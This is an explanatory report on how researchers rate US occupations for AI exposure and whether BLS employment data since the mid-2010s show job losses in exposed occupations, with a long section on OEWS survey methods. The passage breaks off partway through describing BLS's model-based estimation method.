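# Has Employment Fallen in AI-Exposed Occupations? US Labour Data Since the Mid-2010s

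## What AI exposure means, and the labour market in which it is tested

AI exposure is a rating of how far artificial intelligence could do, or already does, an occupation's tasks. To look for an effect of AI on employment, economists in the United States rank occupations by exposure and check, in data from the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), whether the most exposed occupations have lost jobs relative to the rest. Studies have reached different answers, and much of the disagreement comes from which rating, employment series, starting year and age group the researchers choose.

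Researchers study AI's effect on employment indirectly, by comparing occupations, because no official statistic records which jobs AI removed. Each month the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) sorts unemployed people by how they came to be looking for work. *The Employment Situation* (2026) lists people who lost a job or finished a temporary one, people who left one, people returning to the labour force and people entering it for the first time, but has no category for technology. A firm that leaves a post unfilled when its holder retires, because software now does the work, may add nobody to any of these groups. Marlar's *Assessing the Impact of New Technologies on the Labor Market*, a review that the polling company Gallup prepared for BLS before ChatGPT existed, concluded that no statistical agency in any country had a comprehensive way of collecting the necessary data. Comparing occupations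 can establish that exposed ones grew more slowly than others, but it takes further argument to establish that AI was the reason.

### Occupations, tasks and what a rating measures

An occupation is a set of jobs in which people do broadly the same work, and a task is one piece of that work, such as drafting a contract or loading a pallet. US agencies code occupations with the hierarchical Standard Occupational Classification (SOC). Its 2000 version had 821 detailed occupations grouped into roughly 450 broad ones, according to a 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics study of the occupations that writers on automation most often cite as vulnerable. Researchers mostly learn what each occupation involves from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of tasks, abilities and activities. They typically judge how well some technology could handle each item and combine the judgements into a score for the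 occupation.

The number of jobs counted as exposed can depend heavily on the level of the occupational hierarchy used. Some estimates of the jobs threatened by self-driving trucks have used the broad occupation "driver/sales workers and truck drivers", which has three million jobs. The detailed occupation of heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers has 1.7 million, and some of those people drive cement trucks, which never make the long motorway runs that best suit autonomous vehicles. Even people under the same detailed code can do different work. Software may replace an accountant who mainly prepares tax filings and make no difference to another accountant.

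Readers have often mistaken a high exposure score for a forecast of job loss. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US workers held jobs at risk of computerisation, and claims of that kind led to congressional hearings. But their estimate concerned what computers might become able to do, not what employers would decide to do. Economists at the OECD used more detailed information on how tasks vary and arrived at a considerably lower number, as Marlar notes.

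Studies in this field report absolute or relative declines in employment. An absolute decline means that a group of occupations has fewer jobs at the end of a period than at the start. A relative decline means that the group grew more slowly than others, even if it gained jobs. Suppose exposed occupations go from 10 million jobs to 10.2 million while all others go from 20 million to 21.6 million. The exposed group has grown by 2% and the others by 8%, so there is a relative decline of 6 percentage points but no absolute decline. If the exposed group had also grown by 8%, it would have reached 10.8 million jobs. The difference of 600,000 might be reported as "missing jobs", but people need not have lost jobs for this gap to appear, and there may have been no reason to expect the two groups to grow at the same rate.

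Published figures often mix these benchmarks. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023 while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), which is both an absolute and a relative decline. The same article cites an estimate by researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and a group called RAISE US that white-collar employment is 1.5 million below its 2005–2019 trend. "White-collar" is also at best a rough stand-in for an exposure rating.

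### How exposure can remove jobs or add them

When a machine takes over a task, the immediate effect is that each unit of output needs fewer hours of human work. Online booking sites, for instance, reduced the demand for travel agents. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose account Marlar summarises, call this the displacement effect. They contrast it with a productivity effect, in which technology makes workers better at the tasks they keep, as writing software and the internet help lawyers write briefs. They also describe a reinstatement effect, in which automation creates new tasks for people, such as managing information networks.

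Automation can also raise employment through what economists call the scale effect. If it lowers prices, customers buy more, and meeting the extra demand takes workers. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics study's example, partial automation leaves fewer people in each warehouse, but lower retail prices may expand online shopping so much that warehouses employ more people overall. The effect lasts only while demand keeps growing, so once shoppers have moved online, further automation reduces the number of warehouse workers.

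The scale effect preserves employment only if output grows enough to offset the fall in labour per unit. If AI cuts the labour per unit by 20%, output must rise by 25%, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. If wages are half the cost of the product and the firm passes on the whole saving, the price falls by only 10%, and that cut would have to raise sales by 25%. This is perhaps plausible for software, but few people would file more tax returns because accountants charged 10% less.

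A mediocre technology can therefore be worse for employment than a brilliant one. Acemoglu and Restrepo give the example of automated call centres. People tend to solve customers' problems better than voice-recognition software does, but they cost more, so firms may still save money by using the software. Workers then lose their jobs, and the productivity gain is too small to create much demand for labour elsewhere.

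Employers can also rearrange the work and keep the staff. Software that reviews legal documents may leave lawyers with more time for other tasks, some of them new. The "lump of labour" fallacy is the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to share out, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics study warns against making the same mistake about a single occupation. Where jobs do disappear, firms may not replace people who leave, so that the occupation shrinks slowly and without layoffs.

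Displacement has prevailed before. The economist Michael Webb, whose work Marlar also reviews, compared the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks and found large falls in employment and wages in the occupations most exposed to earlier automation, such as software and industrial robots. But an exposure rating identifies only the occupations AI could change, not whether displacement would prevail in them, unless its designer tried to separate the tasks AI would take over from those it would assist. So if employment in the exposed group as a whole stays flat, AI may have had no effect, or it may have shrunk some occupations in the group and enlarged others.

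### Robots, machine learning and language models

"AI" in this literature covers technologies that arrived at different times and affect different workers. Robots do physical work, such as moving goods in warehouses, laying bricks and sewing garments. Machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer, improved quickly from the early 2010s. By 2015 it had greatly improved image recognition, speech recognition and translation, and commentators began to worry about the jobs of drivers and of doctors who read scans. Large language models (LLMs), which read and write text and code, reached the general public when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Programmers, writers and office staff then came to be seen as among the most exposed workers.

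The categories overlap. Marlar defines AI as the automation of cognitive tasks, so a driverless truck involves AI and an ordinary truck does not, since driving is a cognitive task. By that definition, a warehouse robot that recognises parcels counts as both a robot and AI. Still, a rating that suits one technology can be badly wrong for another. Bricklayers are exposed to robots but hardly at all to chatbots, while the reverse is true of copywriters, so using a robot-era rating to test the effects of ChatGPT would identify the wrong workers as exposed.

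If an occupation began to shrink in 2016, LLMs did not start the decline. Machine learning may not have started it either, because older kinds of computing were still affecting jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics study lists office automation, online self-service, e-commerce and offshoring among the changes that began earlier, did not need machine learning or advanced robots, and might not have ended. Its author found these older changes hard to separate from newer ones in practice.

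### The US economy from 2015 to late 2026

Any comparison of employment growth needs a starting date, and the US labour market since 2015 has had few quiet ones.

The years from 2015 to 2019 were steady by comparison. They fell within the longest expansion in the BLS payroll series, which ended after February 2020, when unemployment was 3.5%. According to *Open Market Operations*, the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate from near zero in December 2015 to 2.25–2.50% three years later, then lowered it a little in 2019.

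During the pandemic, payrolls fell by 22.4 million, or 15%, in March and April 2020, compared with an average loss of 3% in the four previous downturns, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) article *COVID-19 ends longest employment expansion in CES history*. Unemployment reached 14.8%. April's fall alone took employment back to its lowest level since early 2011, according to the BLS's *Payroll employment down 20.5 million in April 2020* (2020). The four largest monthly gains in the series followed from May to August. Leisure and hospitality lost the most jobs, and language models can do little of the work of cooks and waiters. In a study that starts in the spring of 2020, the reopening of restaurants will therefore appear as a relative decline in office work.

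A hiring boom followed. In March 2021, payrolls were still about 8 million short of their old level, and employers competed to hire while the Federal Reserve held its interest rate near zero. The job openings rate, the share of all filled and unfilled jobs that are vacant, rose from 4.8% in January 2021 to a peak of 7.5% in March 2022, according to BLS data in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026).

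The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that same month. It lifted its target range from 0–0.25% to 3.75–4.00% by early November 2022 and to 5.25–5.50% by July 2023. ChatGPT appeared eight months after job openings peaked and during the steepest rise in interest rates of the whole period. Anyone who dates the AI era from November 2022 has to account for both.

Since 2023 employers have hired little and dismissed few. The Federal Reserve cut rates from September 2024, reaching 3.50–3.75% by December 2025, but hiring did not revive quickly. In November 2025 unemployment was 4.6% and payrolls had barely changed since April, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2025). The job openings rate fell to a low of 4% in December 2025 and recovered to 4.6% by October 2026. That month, however, employers hired at a rate of only 3.4% and laid off or discharged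 1% of their workers, which Irwin describes as near historic lows. In such a market, people with jobs are fairly secure but job seekers struggle, whatever effect AI has. Inflation had also persisted, and the Federal Reserve (2026) voted 12–0 in September to raise rates again. The range stood at 3.75–4% in late October, according to Morningstar's *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026).

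In November 2026, the latest month with national figures, payrolls fell by 6,000, against forecasts of a gain of 86,000, and unemployment fell from 4.1% to 4.0% (Sellers, 2026, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*). The fall in payrolls means little, because BLS treats a monthly change as statistically significant only if it is about 122,000 or more. The revisions are more informative. BLS cut its earlier figures for September and October by 78,000 jobs, which left average growth over three months at about 47,000.

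Small shifts in the period also change average job growth. BLS put it at 48,000 a month for the year to September 2026. *Payroll employment increased by 885,000 from October 2025 to October 2026* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) implies about 74,000 a month for the year to October. The later period drops October 2025, when payrolls fell by 140,000, and adds October 2026, which BLS first reported as a gain of 165,000.

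Unemployment has fallen even though employers are hiring very little, mainly because fewer people are looking for work. The labour force shrank by 178,000 in November and by a million over the year, according to Rainey (2026), *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. The economist Dean Baker, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), estimates that with net immigration near zero, 47,000 new jobs a month are enough to keep the unemployment rate from rising. People who lose their jobs also take a long time to find another, with the average spell of unemployment reaching 27.4 weeks, the longest since December 2021. Because a shrinking workforce can hide weak demand for labour, low unemployment is weaker evidence against an effect of AI than it looks.

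Much of October's rise in job openings came from two fields that Irwin counts among the most vulnerable to AI: finance and insurance, with 162,000 more openings, and professional and business services, with 108,000 more. But openings may not lead to hires, and these figures cover whole industries, which employ people in many occupations. A bank employs guards and cleaners as well as analysts. To find out what has happened to the analysts, researchers need a rating of each occupation's AI exposure and a count of the people in it.

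## How researchers rate occupations for exposure

Researchers cannot measure exposure directly, so they estimate it from O*NET's descriptions of occupations. Since 2013 they have differed over which parts of the description to judge, who or what should judge them, and how to turn the judgements into one number. As a result, an occupation near the top of one rating can be at the bottom of another.

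### Ratings from before ChatGPT

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations. Their 47% figure comes from these estimates. They and a group of machine-learning researchers first labelled 70 occupations by hand, choosing only those they felt surest about. An occupation got a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise.

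To rate the remaining occupations, *The Future of Employment* uses nine O*NET variables that measure things that were hard for machines. Three concern the hands and body (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces), two concern creativity (originality and fine arts), and four concern other people (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring). A statistical classifier learned how occupations labelled 1 (automatable) differed from those labelled 0 (not automatable) on these variables. It combines an occupation's nine values into a single number, f, and converts that into a probability that the occupation is automatable, 1/(1 + e^−f), so an f of 0 gives 50% and an f of 2 gives about 88%.

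A score of 0.88 therefore means that an occupation resembles those the researchers had called fully automatable, not that 88% of its jobs will disappear or that machines can do 88% of the work. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) add in *AI and jobs* that it is unclear whether the classifier sorted the occupations correctly. They find some results surprising, such as the high probabilities for cooks and waiters.

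In 2018, Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock rated individual work activities instead of whole occupations. According to Steele and Cruz's *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), they had people on a crowdsourcing site score 2,069 O*NET work activities on 23 criteria. These included how routine the activity is, whether there are data to learn from, whether a computer can read the inputs and outputs, and how serious a mistake would be. An occupation's "suitability for machine learning" is the average over its tasks, on a scale from 1 to 5. Most occupations mix suitable and unsuitable work, so the averages bunch together. In Steele and Cruz's recalculation, the scores ranged only from 2.83 to 3.91, with a standard deviation of 0.11, and morticians ranked second highest. Very small differences therefore decide which occupations count as the most exposed.

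Webb's measure uses patent text instead of a panel of judges. Webb found AI patents by searching for terms such as "neural network", took verb–noun pairs such as "diagnose, disease" from their titles, and looked for similar pairs in O*NET's task descriptions. Tasks with more overlap score higher, and an occupation's score is a weighted average of its tasks' scores. The same procedure with other patents gives separate scores for robots and software. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (Webb, 2019) found low-wage jobs most exposed to robots, middle-wage jobs to software and high-wage jobs to AI, so merging the three scores would lose most of the information in them.

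Patents are a poor guide to exposure to language models, however, because inventors can patent a scientific instrument more easily than a product that passes text to someone else's chatbot. Steele and Cruz suggest this as one reason physical and scientific jobs rank so high on Webb's AI score, where wastewater treatment operators come first.

Felten, Raj and Seamans based their index, first published in 2018 and expanded in 2021, on the abilities each occupation requires. They listed ten applications of AI, including image recognition, translation, reading comprehension and abstract strategy games. They then asked 2,000 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 200 per application, whether that application could be used for each of 52 O*NET abilities, which range from oral comprehension to arm-hand steadiness. An occupation's score depends on how important and how common the exposed abilities are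 in it. The researchers rescaled the scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries score highest. Because the respondents judged abilities rather than tasks, an occupation scores high if it draws on speech and reasoning, whatever it uses them for.

### Rating tasks for language models

For LLMs the standard rating is a task-by-task one by three researchers at OpenAI and Rock, of the 2018 team. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, took the 19,265 tasks in O*NET and considered for each whether access to an LLM would cut the time it takes by at least half without loss of quality. They used three labels:

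- E0, no exposure: the model would not halve the time, or the quality would suffer.
- E1, direct exposure: a chatbot alone would halve the time.
- E2, exposure through software: a chatbot alone would not be enough, but somebody could build software on top of it that would be. A tool that searches a company's own records is an example. Tasks that require the system to read or make images also count here.

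The researchers labelled the clearly physical activities themselves, and annotators experienced in reviewing GPT models' output labelled most of the others. GPT-4 separately rated the whole set and chose the same label as the humans about 66% of the time. The human annotators knew what language models could do but came from a narrow range of occupations, so they often judged work they had never done.

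The main score, which the researchers call β, is

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2,

where E1 and E2 are the shares of an occupation's tasks with each label. The half weight allows for the extra investment that the software would need. In most of the calculations, tasks that O*NET calls "core" count twice as much as "supplemental" ones.

Take an invented occupation, the community-hall organiser, with five tasks.

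| Task | Status | Label | Weight | Weight × value of label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write leaflets for events | Core | E1 | 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Answer enquiries from the hall's booking records | Core | E2 | 2 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 |
| Set out chairs and stalls | Core | E0 | 2 | 2 × 0 = 0 |
| Copy figures from scanned invoices | Supplemental | E2 | 1 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Walk round to check the fire exits | Supplemental | E0 | 1 | 1 × 0 = 0 |
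| Total | | | 8 | 3.5 |

The score is 3.5/8, or about 0.44. If only E1 tasks counted, it would be 2/8, or 0.25. If E2 tasks counted in full, it would be 5/8, or about 0.63. If a highly exposed occupation is one that scores above 0.5, the organiser qualifies only on the last count, which gives full weight to tasks requiring software that may not exist yet. Across the economy, Eloundou and colleagues found from the human ratings that 2.3% of occupations had at least half their tasks exposed when only E1 tasks counted, 21.6% when E2 tasks counted half and 47.3% when they counted in full.

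The score gives every core task equal weight, however long it takes, so it is not a share of working time. Setting out chairs may take the organiser all morning and the leaflet twenty minutes, but both are core tasks and count equally. Similarly, barbers get a fairly high score because cutting hair is just one item on a list that also includes appointments and bookkeeping. The score also doesn't distinguish between a model that replaces the organiser and one that helps the organiser finish work sooner.

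Researchers now often use a language model to rate tasks, which is cheap but makes the result depend on the model. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2026) compares nine models' ratings of the same British tasks, using a similar set of labels but a threshold of 25% of the time saved instead of half. The models ranked jobs in much the same order, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. But the share of British jobs that scored above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. Claims that one occupation is more exposed than another are therefore much safer than claims about what share of all jobs is highly exposed. Even the ranking could be wrong, because comparing the models with one another would not reveal a mistake they all share.

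### Ratings from recorded use

AI companies also hold records of what people ask their systems to do. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic used queries to the company's model, Claude, from August and November 2025 to build a measure of "observed exposure". As Steele and Cruz describe it, a task scores zero if it drew fewer than 100 queries, or if its β in the 2023 rating was below 0.5. Any other task scores

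0.5 + 0.5 × (automated share),

where the automated share is the proportion of use in which people handed the task over to Claude instead of working through it together with the model. A task that people only ever did with Claude's help scores 0.5, and one that they handed over 60% of the time scores 0.8. The researchers then averaged the tasks, weighting them by an estimate of the time each one takes. Occupations range from 0 to 0.73, with a mean of just 0.08.

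The measure combines recent data on Claude use with task ratings from 2023. If the 2023 raters marked a task E0, it scores zero no matter how often people now use Claude for it.

Microsoft researchers built a comparable score from conversations, mostly from 2024, with the company's assistant, Copilot. According to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published in 2026, they matched the conversations to O*NET's "intermediate work activities", which are broader than tasks, and then matched those activities to occupations. The score reflects how often Copilot succeeded and whether it did, or helped with, at least a moderate part of the activity.

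Neither measure identifies the user's occupation. When a shopkeeper asks a chatbot to draft a lease, the query counts towards occupations whose work includes drafting leases, such as law, even if no lawyer has used the chatbot. Scores also depend on which product is studied. Steele and Cruz compared a week of Claude queries with the use of ChatGPT at work and found that both ranked high for creative thinking and working with computers. ChatGPT also ranked very high for making decisions and getting information, and Claude for teaching and advising. About 85% of tasks had no Claude queries that week. A low score may mean that AI isn't useful for the work, or that the people who do it prefer another company's product.

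### The BLS categories of August 2026

To accompany its 2025–35 projections, BLS combined five existing exposure ratings and sorted 831 occupations into four groups. Three of the ratings are theoretical, meaning they rate what AI could do: Felten, Raj and Seamans's index, the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, and a version of the Eloundou ratings for which Eisfeldt, Schubert, Taska and Zhang used an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to label the tasks. The other two are the usage scores from Anthropic and Microsoft.

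The five ratings use incompatible scales, so BLS converted each score to a percentile rank, the share of occupations with a strictly lower score on the same rating. If 600 of 800 rated occupations score lower than accountants, accountants get 0.75. The 2023 LLM ratings come in six versions, three by humans and three by GPT-4. BLS ranked occupations on all six and took each occupation's median rank.

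Some ratings do not cover every occupation. Five sources rating 831 occupations would give 4,155 ratings, but 211 were missing. These gaps affected 75 occupations, or about one in eleven. BLS filled them with predictions based on the other ratings and the occupation's broad SOC group, so the categories of these 75 occupations are based partly on estimates.

Each occupation then gets two medians, one of its three theoretical ranks and one of its two usage ranks. For example, an occupation with theoretical ranks of 0.60, 0.82 and 0.86 and usage ranks of 0.50 and 0.70 has medians of 0.82 and 0.60 (the median of two values is their average). Finally, a clustering algorithm groups occupations with similar pairs of medians into "low", "moderate", "high" and "very high" exposure.

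Using medians prevents one outlying rating from deciding the result, but the five sources are not fully independent. Two of the three theoretical ratings use the same E0–E2 scheme, and when they agree closely, the median stays close to them whatever the occupation's Felten rating. Anthropic's score also uses the scheme to decide which tasks can count. A mistake in the 2023 labels could therefore affect the BLS categories through two sources, and a flaw in the scheme through three.

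BLS states explicitly that the categories do not forecast employment or wages, estimate how likely employers are to adopt AI or replace workers with it, or separate automation from assistance. An occupation in the "low" group is not necessarily safe. The categories are also purely relative. If AI became able to do twice as many tasks in every occupation, the ranks and groups would not change.

The agency also lists measurement problems. Its theoretical sources describe AI as of mid-2023 or earlier, its usage sources may overrepresent early adopters, and most of the five sources leave out image and video generation. All five treat an occupation as a set of separate items, so they cannot account for bottlenecks. An AI system that does nine out of ten steps may save very little time if the tenth delays the whole process.

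### Where the ratings disagree

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues converted several ratings to the same occupational codes and calculated each one's correlation with the logarithm of median wages. The correlation can range from −1 to 1, and is positive if higher-paid occupations tend to be rated as more exposed and negative if they tend to be rated as less exposed.

| Rating | Correlation with pay | Among the five highest-scoring occupations |
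|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | −0.56 | Data entry keyers, insurance underwriters |
| Suitability for machine learning | −0.07 | Concierges, mechanical drafters |
| Webb, AI score | 0.27 | Marine engineers, astronomers |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | 0.54 | Genetic counsellors, financial examiners |
| Eloundou and colleagues | 0.42 | Survey researchers, interpreters and translators |

The oldest rating finds low-paid jobs the most exposed, while the newer ones find high-paid jobs the most exposed. This reversal came before ChatGPT and was already present in Webb's AI score in 2019. Part of it comes from how the ratings were designed. Frey and Osborne assumed that originality, negotiation and persuasion would protect a job, and well-paid jobs tend to need all three. Later researchers either dropped that assumption or looked for signs of AI in analysis and language tasks, which well-paid people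 do a lot of. Even in the newer ratings, exposure does not keep rising up to the jobs that need the most training. Eloundou and colleagues found that no workers in the jobs needing the least preparation were in occupations with β above 0.5, compared with 34.5% in jobs that typically need a bachelor's degree and 26.5% in those that need the most training.

Ratings reversed most sharply for manual work. Frey and Osborne used dishwashing as their example of a job that computers could take over more easily than public relations, because dishwashing requires little social intelligence. Ten years later, human annotators rated public relations specialists among the five occupations most exposed to LLMs, with a β of 0.81. Dishwashers were among 34 occupations with no exposed tasks, along with short-order cooks, stonemasons, foundry mould makers, meat packers and roofers' helpers.

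Across occupations generally, higher exposure to robots goes with lower exposure to LLMs. Eloundou and colleagues found that, with other ratings and pay held constant, each extra point on Webb's robot score, which runs from 1 to 100, went with a human-rated LLM score about 0.0037 lower. A 50-point difference in the robot score therefore corresponds to a difference of nearly 0.19 in the LLM score, which averages 0.29 across occupations.

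If factories and kitchens shed 5% of their jobs while offices add 5%, a researcher who rates occupations by exposure to robots will report that exposed occupations shrank, while one who rates them by exposure to LLMs will report that they grew. Both will have used the same employment data correctly. Readers can therefore learn very little from a reported "fall in exposed jobs" unless they know which rating the researcher used.

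Clerical jobs, grouped as office and administrative support, score high on Frey and Osborne's rating and fairly high on the LLM ratings. Steele and Cruz found that telemarketers rank in the top two occupations on both Frey and Osborne's rating and a separate automation score that Eloundou's team published. A fall in clerical employment therefore counts as a fall in exposed jobs under either rating, so it cannot show which technology, if any, was responsible.

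How closely two ratings agree also depends on how one compares them. Steele and Cruz found that the Felten index and the automation score from Eloundou's team were one of the best-matched pairs. Eloundou and colleagues found hardly any link between their main score and an earlier version of the index after holding the other ratings constant. The index may overlap with their score only where it also overlaps with the other ratings.

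Some researchers average the ratings from several methods. This suits Steele and Cruz, who want to advise people choosing a career without relying on one method. Averaging works less well for testing effects on employment, because it can give high ratings to occupations that no single technology has threatened together. In the average that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues calculated, two such occupations, data entry keyers and atmospheric scientists, rank first and second.

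### Matching the rating to the period

An exposure rating describes a technology at one moment, but researchers may compare it with decades of employment data. In *Towards the Terminator Economy*, Colombo, Mercorio and colleagues (2024) had three language models score how well current AI and robots could do each O*NET task, then compared the scores with employment growth from 2003 to 2023. They found a positive association and interpreted it as a sign that AI raises productivity. But the models that produced the scores, and much of the technology they scored, did not exist for most of those years. Employment growth between 2003 and 2007 can help describe the kind of occupation that scores high, but it can't show how chatbots affected that occupation.

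Applying the 2023 LLM rating to 2015–19 raises the same problem. Language models cannot explain slow growth in the high-scoring occupations in those years, but older software might. Eloundou and colleagues found that their scores rise with Webb's software score and with the amount of routine mental work in an occupation, so LLM-exposed occupations are to some extent those that office computing had been changing for years.

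The rating is still useful for the years before ChatGPT because it lets researchers check for a pre-trend, which here means an existing gap in employment growth between more and less exposed occupations. A researcher who finds one should hesitate to attribute a similar gap after 2022 to ChatGPT.

O*NET updates its task lists as work changes, so ratings based on a recent list can miss earlier exposure. If software took over one of an occupation's tasks in 2016 and O*NET later removed that task, a rating based on the 2023 list would not count it.

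For 2015–19 it makes more sense to use a rating designed for the machine learning of the time. Acemoglu and colleagues studied US job advertisements from 2010 to 2018. In that study, according to Steele and Cruz, the Felten index predicted which firms would advertise more AI jobs somewhat better than Webb's score or suitability for machine learning did. This supports using the index as a guide to where firms were taking up AI, but not to where workers were being harmed.

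Ratings also go out of date as AI improves. The 2023 annotators had to imagine a model that could take in no more than 2,000 words and had no information about the past year unless the user supplied it. If the community-hall organiser had a chatbot that could search the booking records and read the invoices by itself, both E2 tasks would become E1. The score would rise from 0.44 to 0.63, though the job would be the same. A study of employment in 2026 that relies on the 2023 labels may therefore classify some occupations as less exposed even though AI has since become able to change them.

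## How the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts jobs by occupation

The most detailed count of US jobs by occupation comes from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) survey, which BLS runs every year. BLS designed it to describe the labour market at one point in time, but looking for an effect of AI requires comparing at least two. Three other series cover some of what OEWS leaves out, but each has problems too.

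### Who is in the annual survey

OEWS surveys establishments, which are single workplaces such as shops, factories or offices. BLS draws the sample from a list of about 8.8 million establishments whose employers must by law file unemployment insurance reports. Each May and November, state agencies contact a new panel of 186,000 to 189,000 establishments and ask about everyone on the payroll for the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. BLS then combines six panels, covering three years, into a sample of about 1.1 million establishments. The May 2025 estimates use every panel from November 2022 to May 2025, according to BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics May 2025 Survey Methods*.

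An establishment sampled in one panel cannot be in the next five. BLS includes the largest employers once in each three-year cycle and picks the rest at random, with larger establishments more likely to be chosen. As a result, the sample contains about one in eight establishments, but these employ about 55% of all workers. For the May 2025 estimates, 66.2% of sampled establishments responded. Federal executive agencies and most of state government supply full staff records every year, and BLS uses only the most recent records.

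Employers report job titles and duties, and OEWS staff use these to assign SOC codes. They classify workers by the work they do, so someone who trained as an engineer but works as a drafter counts as a drafter. A worker who does the work of two occupations is counted in the one that needs more skill. Jobs can therefore move between occupations without anyone being out of work. If a firm automates its bookkeeping and gives the bookkeeper a sales job, OEWS will count one fewer bookkeeper and one more salesperson.

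The OEWS survey covers only wage and salary jobs. It leaves out the self-employed, partners in unincorporated firms, people who work for private households, unpaid family workers, the armed forces and most farms. Leaving out the self-employed is the most serious gap for a study of language models, because many writers, translators and illustrators are freelancers. If a publisher replaces freelance illustrators with an image generator, OEWS employment will not change. OEWS also counts jobs rather than people, so a person with two part-time jobs counts twice.

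The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes employment and pay for about 830 occupations. The figures cover the country, the states and some 530 smaller areas, and the national figures are also broken down by industry. They refer to May and normally come out the following spring. According to the BLS *Occupational Employment and Wages Technical Note*, the May 2025 estimates took longer because federal funding lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025. The response rate for that panel was within the normal range.

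Each estimate has a standard error. In the agency's example, an occupation with an estimated 5,000 jobs and a standard error of 2% has a 90% confidence interval of 4,840 to 5,160. This interval reflects the uncertainty from using a sample, but not errors from employers misdescribing jobs or any bias from the third of sampled employers who do not respond.

### Why BLS discourages comparisons over time

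The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions* page says the agency "does not encourage the use of OEWS data for time-series analysis". State agencies help collect the data, and at least one gives the same advice. *OEWS Wages*, from California's Employment Development Department, describes the survey as a set of point-in-time estimates.

The main obstacle to tracking changes over time is that BLS pools survey panels from different dates. BLS knows from the insurance records how many people each industry employs, so it can update industry totals, but it has no such record for occupations. To use answers that are up to two and a half years old, it has to assume that the mix of occupations within an industry, which it calls the staffing pattern, changes slowly. This assumption rules out a sudden effect of AI on an occupation. Where the mix does change quickly, the published figure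 is in effect a three-year moving average.

Suppose an industry keeps a constant 1 million jobs, but one occupation's share of them drops at once from 10% to 4%, just after a May panel. Under the method that BLS used until the May 2020 estimates, each panel supplied about a sixth of the total. A year later, two of the six panels are new, and the estimated share is

(4 × 10% + 2 × 4%) / 6 = 8%.

The estimate is 6% after four new panels and reaches the true 4% only after six. The occupation lost 60,000 jobs at once, but the estimates show a loss of 20,000 a year for three years. A researcher would conclude that the occupation was still shrinking in the third year, although its employment had not changed since the first.

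Estimates for consecutive years share four of their six panels. To compare estimates that share no panels, a researcher has to choose years at least three apart, such as May 2022 and May 2025. But even the May 2022 estimates mix staffing from before and during the pandemic, because their panels go back to November 2019. The oldest panel in the May 2025 estimates has a reference date of 12 November 2022, more than two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

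### Breaks in the series since 2015

BLS has also changed the survey several times. Until 2017 each panel had about 200,000 establishments, according to the BLS *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics* handbook. Current panels are about 6% smaller. The smaller sample alone should raise random error by only about 3% and should not bias estimates up or down.

Two other changes in the May 2017 estimates cause more problems. BLS merged 21 detailed occupations that employers found hard to tell apart into 10 broader ones, which ended their separate series. It also added some home-care establishments that it had previously classed as private households, which the survey excludes. Employment in care occupations may therefore appear to jump in 2017. Most of that work is physical, so the jump could exaggerate growth in low-exposure occupations and make exposed ones seem to fall behind.

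In November 2017, BLS stopped sending medium and large employers a printed list of occupations to fill in. These employers had tended to fit their staff into the titles on the list. Since then, they have reported their own job titles, and OEWS staff have assigned the occupation codes. Because the estimates pool several panels, this change entered them one panel at a time, so its effects could easily be mistaken for a gradual trend.

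The next break came when the occupational codes changed. The estimates for May 2012 to May 2018 use the 2010 version of the SOC, and those from May 2021 use the 2018 version. For May 2019 and May 2020, BLS had some panels coded under each version, so it published a hybrid with some combined occupations that exist in neither. Data scientists, for example, first got their own code in the 2018 version, and OEWS has no separate figures for them before May 2021 because they were counted under other codes.

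An occupation's definition can also change while its title stays similar. In the 2010 revision, market research analysts became "market research analysts and marketing specialists", a group that also includes people who run marketing campaigns and do no research. If the two series are joined, part of the apparent boom in market research comes from the new definition. Researchers can avoid this by combining occupations into groups that match in both versions, though a large group may mix jobs with very different exposure to AI.

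The pandemic reduced response rates for the May 2020 and May 2021 estimates. BLS also replaced its estimation method in May 2021, and the new occupation codes took full effect that year. Any change between the May 2020 and May 2021 estimates therefore combines the effects of the economy reopening, the new codes and the new method. BLS recalculated the 2015 to 2020 estimates with the new method and released them for research, according to its *New estimation methodology* notice. A study that uses them has one method throughout but must still account for the change of codes.

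### How the model-based method works

Under the old method, BLS gave each responding establishment a weight, roughly the number of establishments it represented, and scaled the results to the known industry totals. With the new method, MB3, BLS produces an estimate for each of the 8.8 million establishments and adds up the estimates.

1. BLS takes the establishment's total employment from the insurance records, averaging the latest November and May.
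2. If the establishment responded in the past three years and has not changed much since, BLS uses the staffing pattern it reported, scaled to its current size. It must still have the same industry, area and type of owner, and its employment must be within 50%, or within five jobs, of what it reported.
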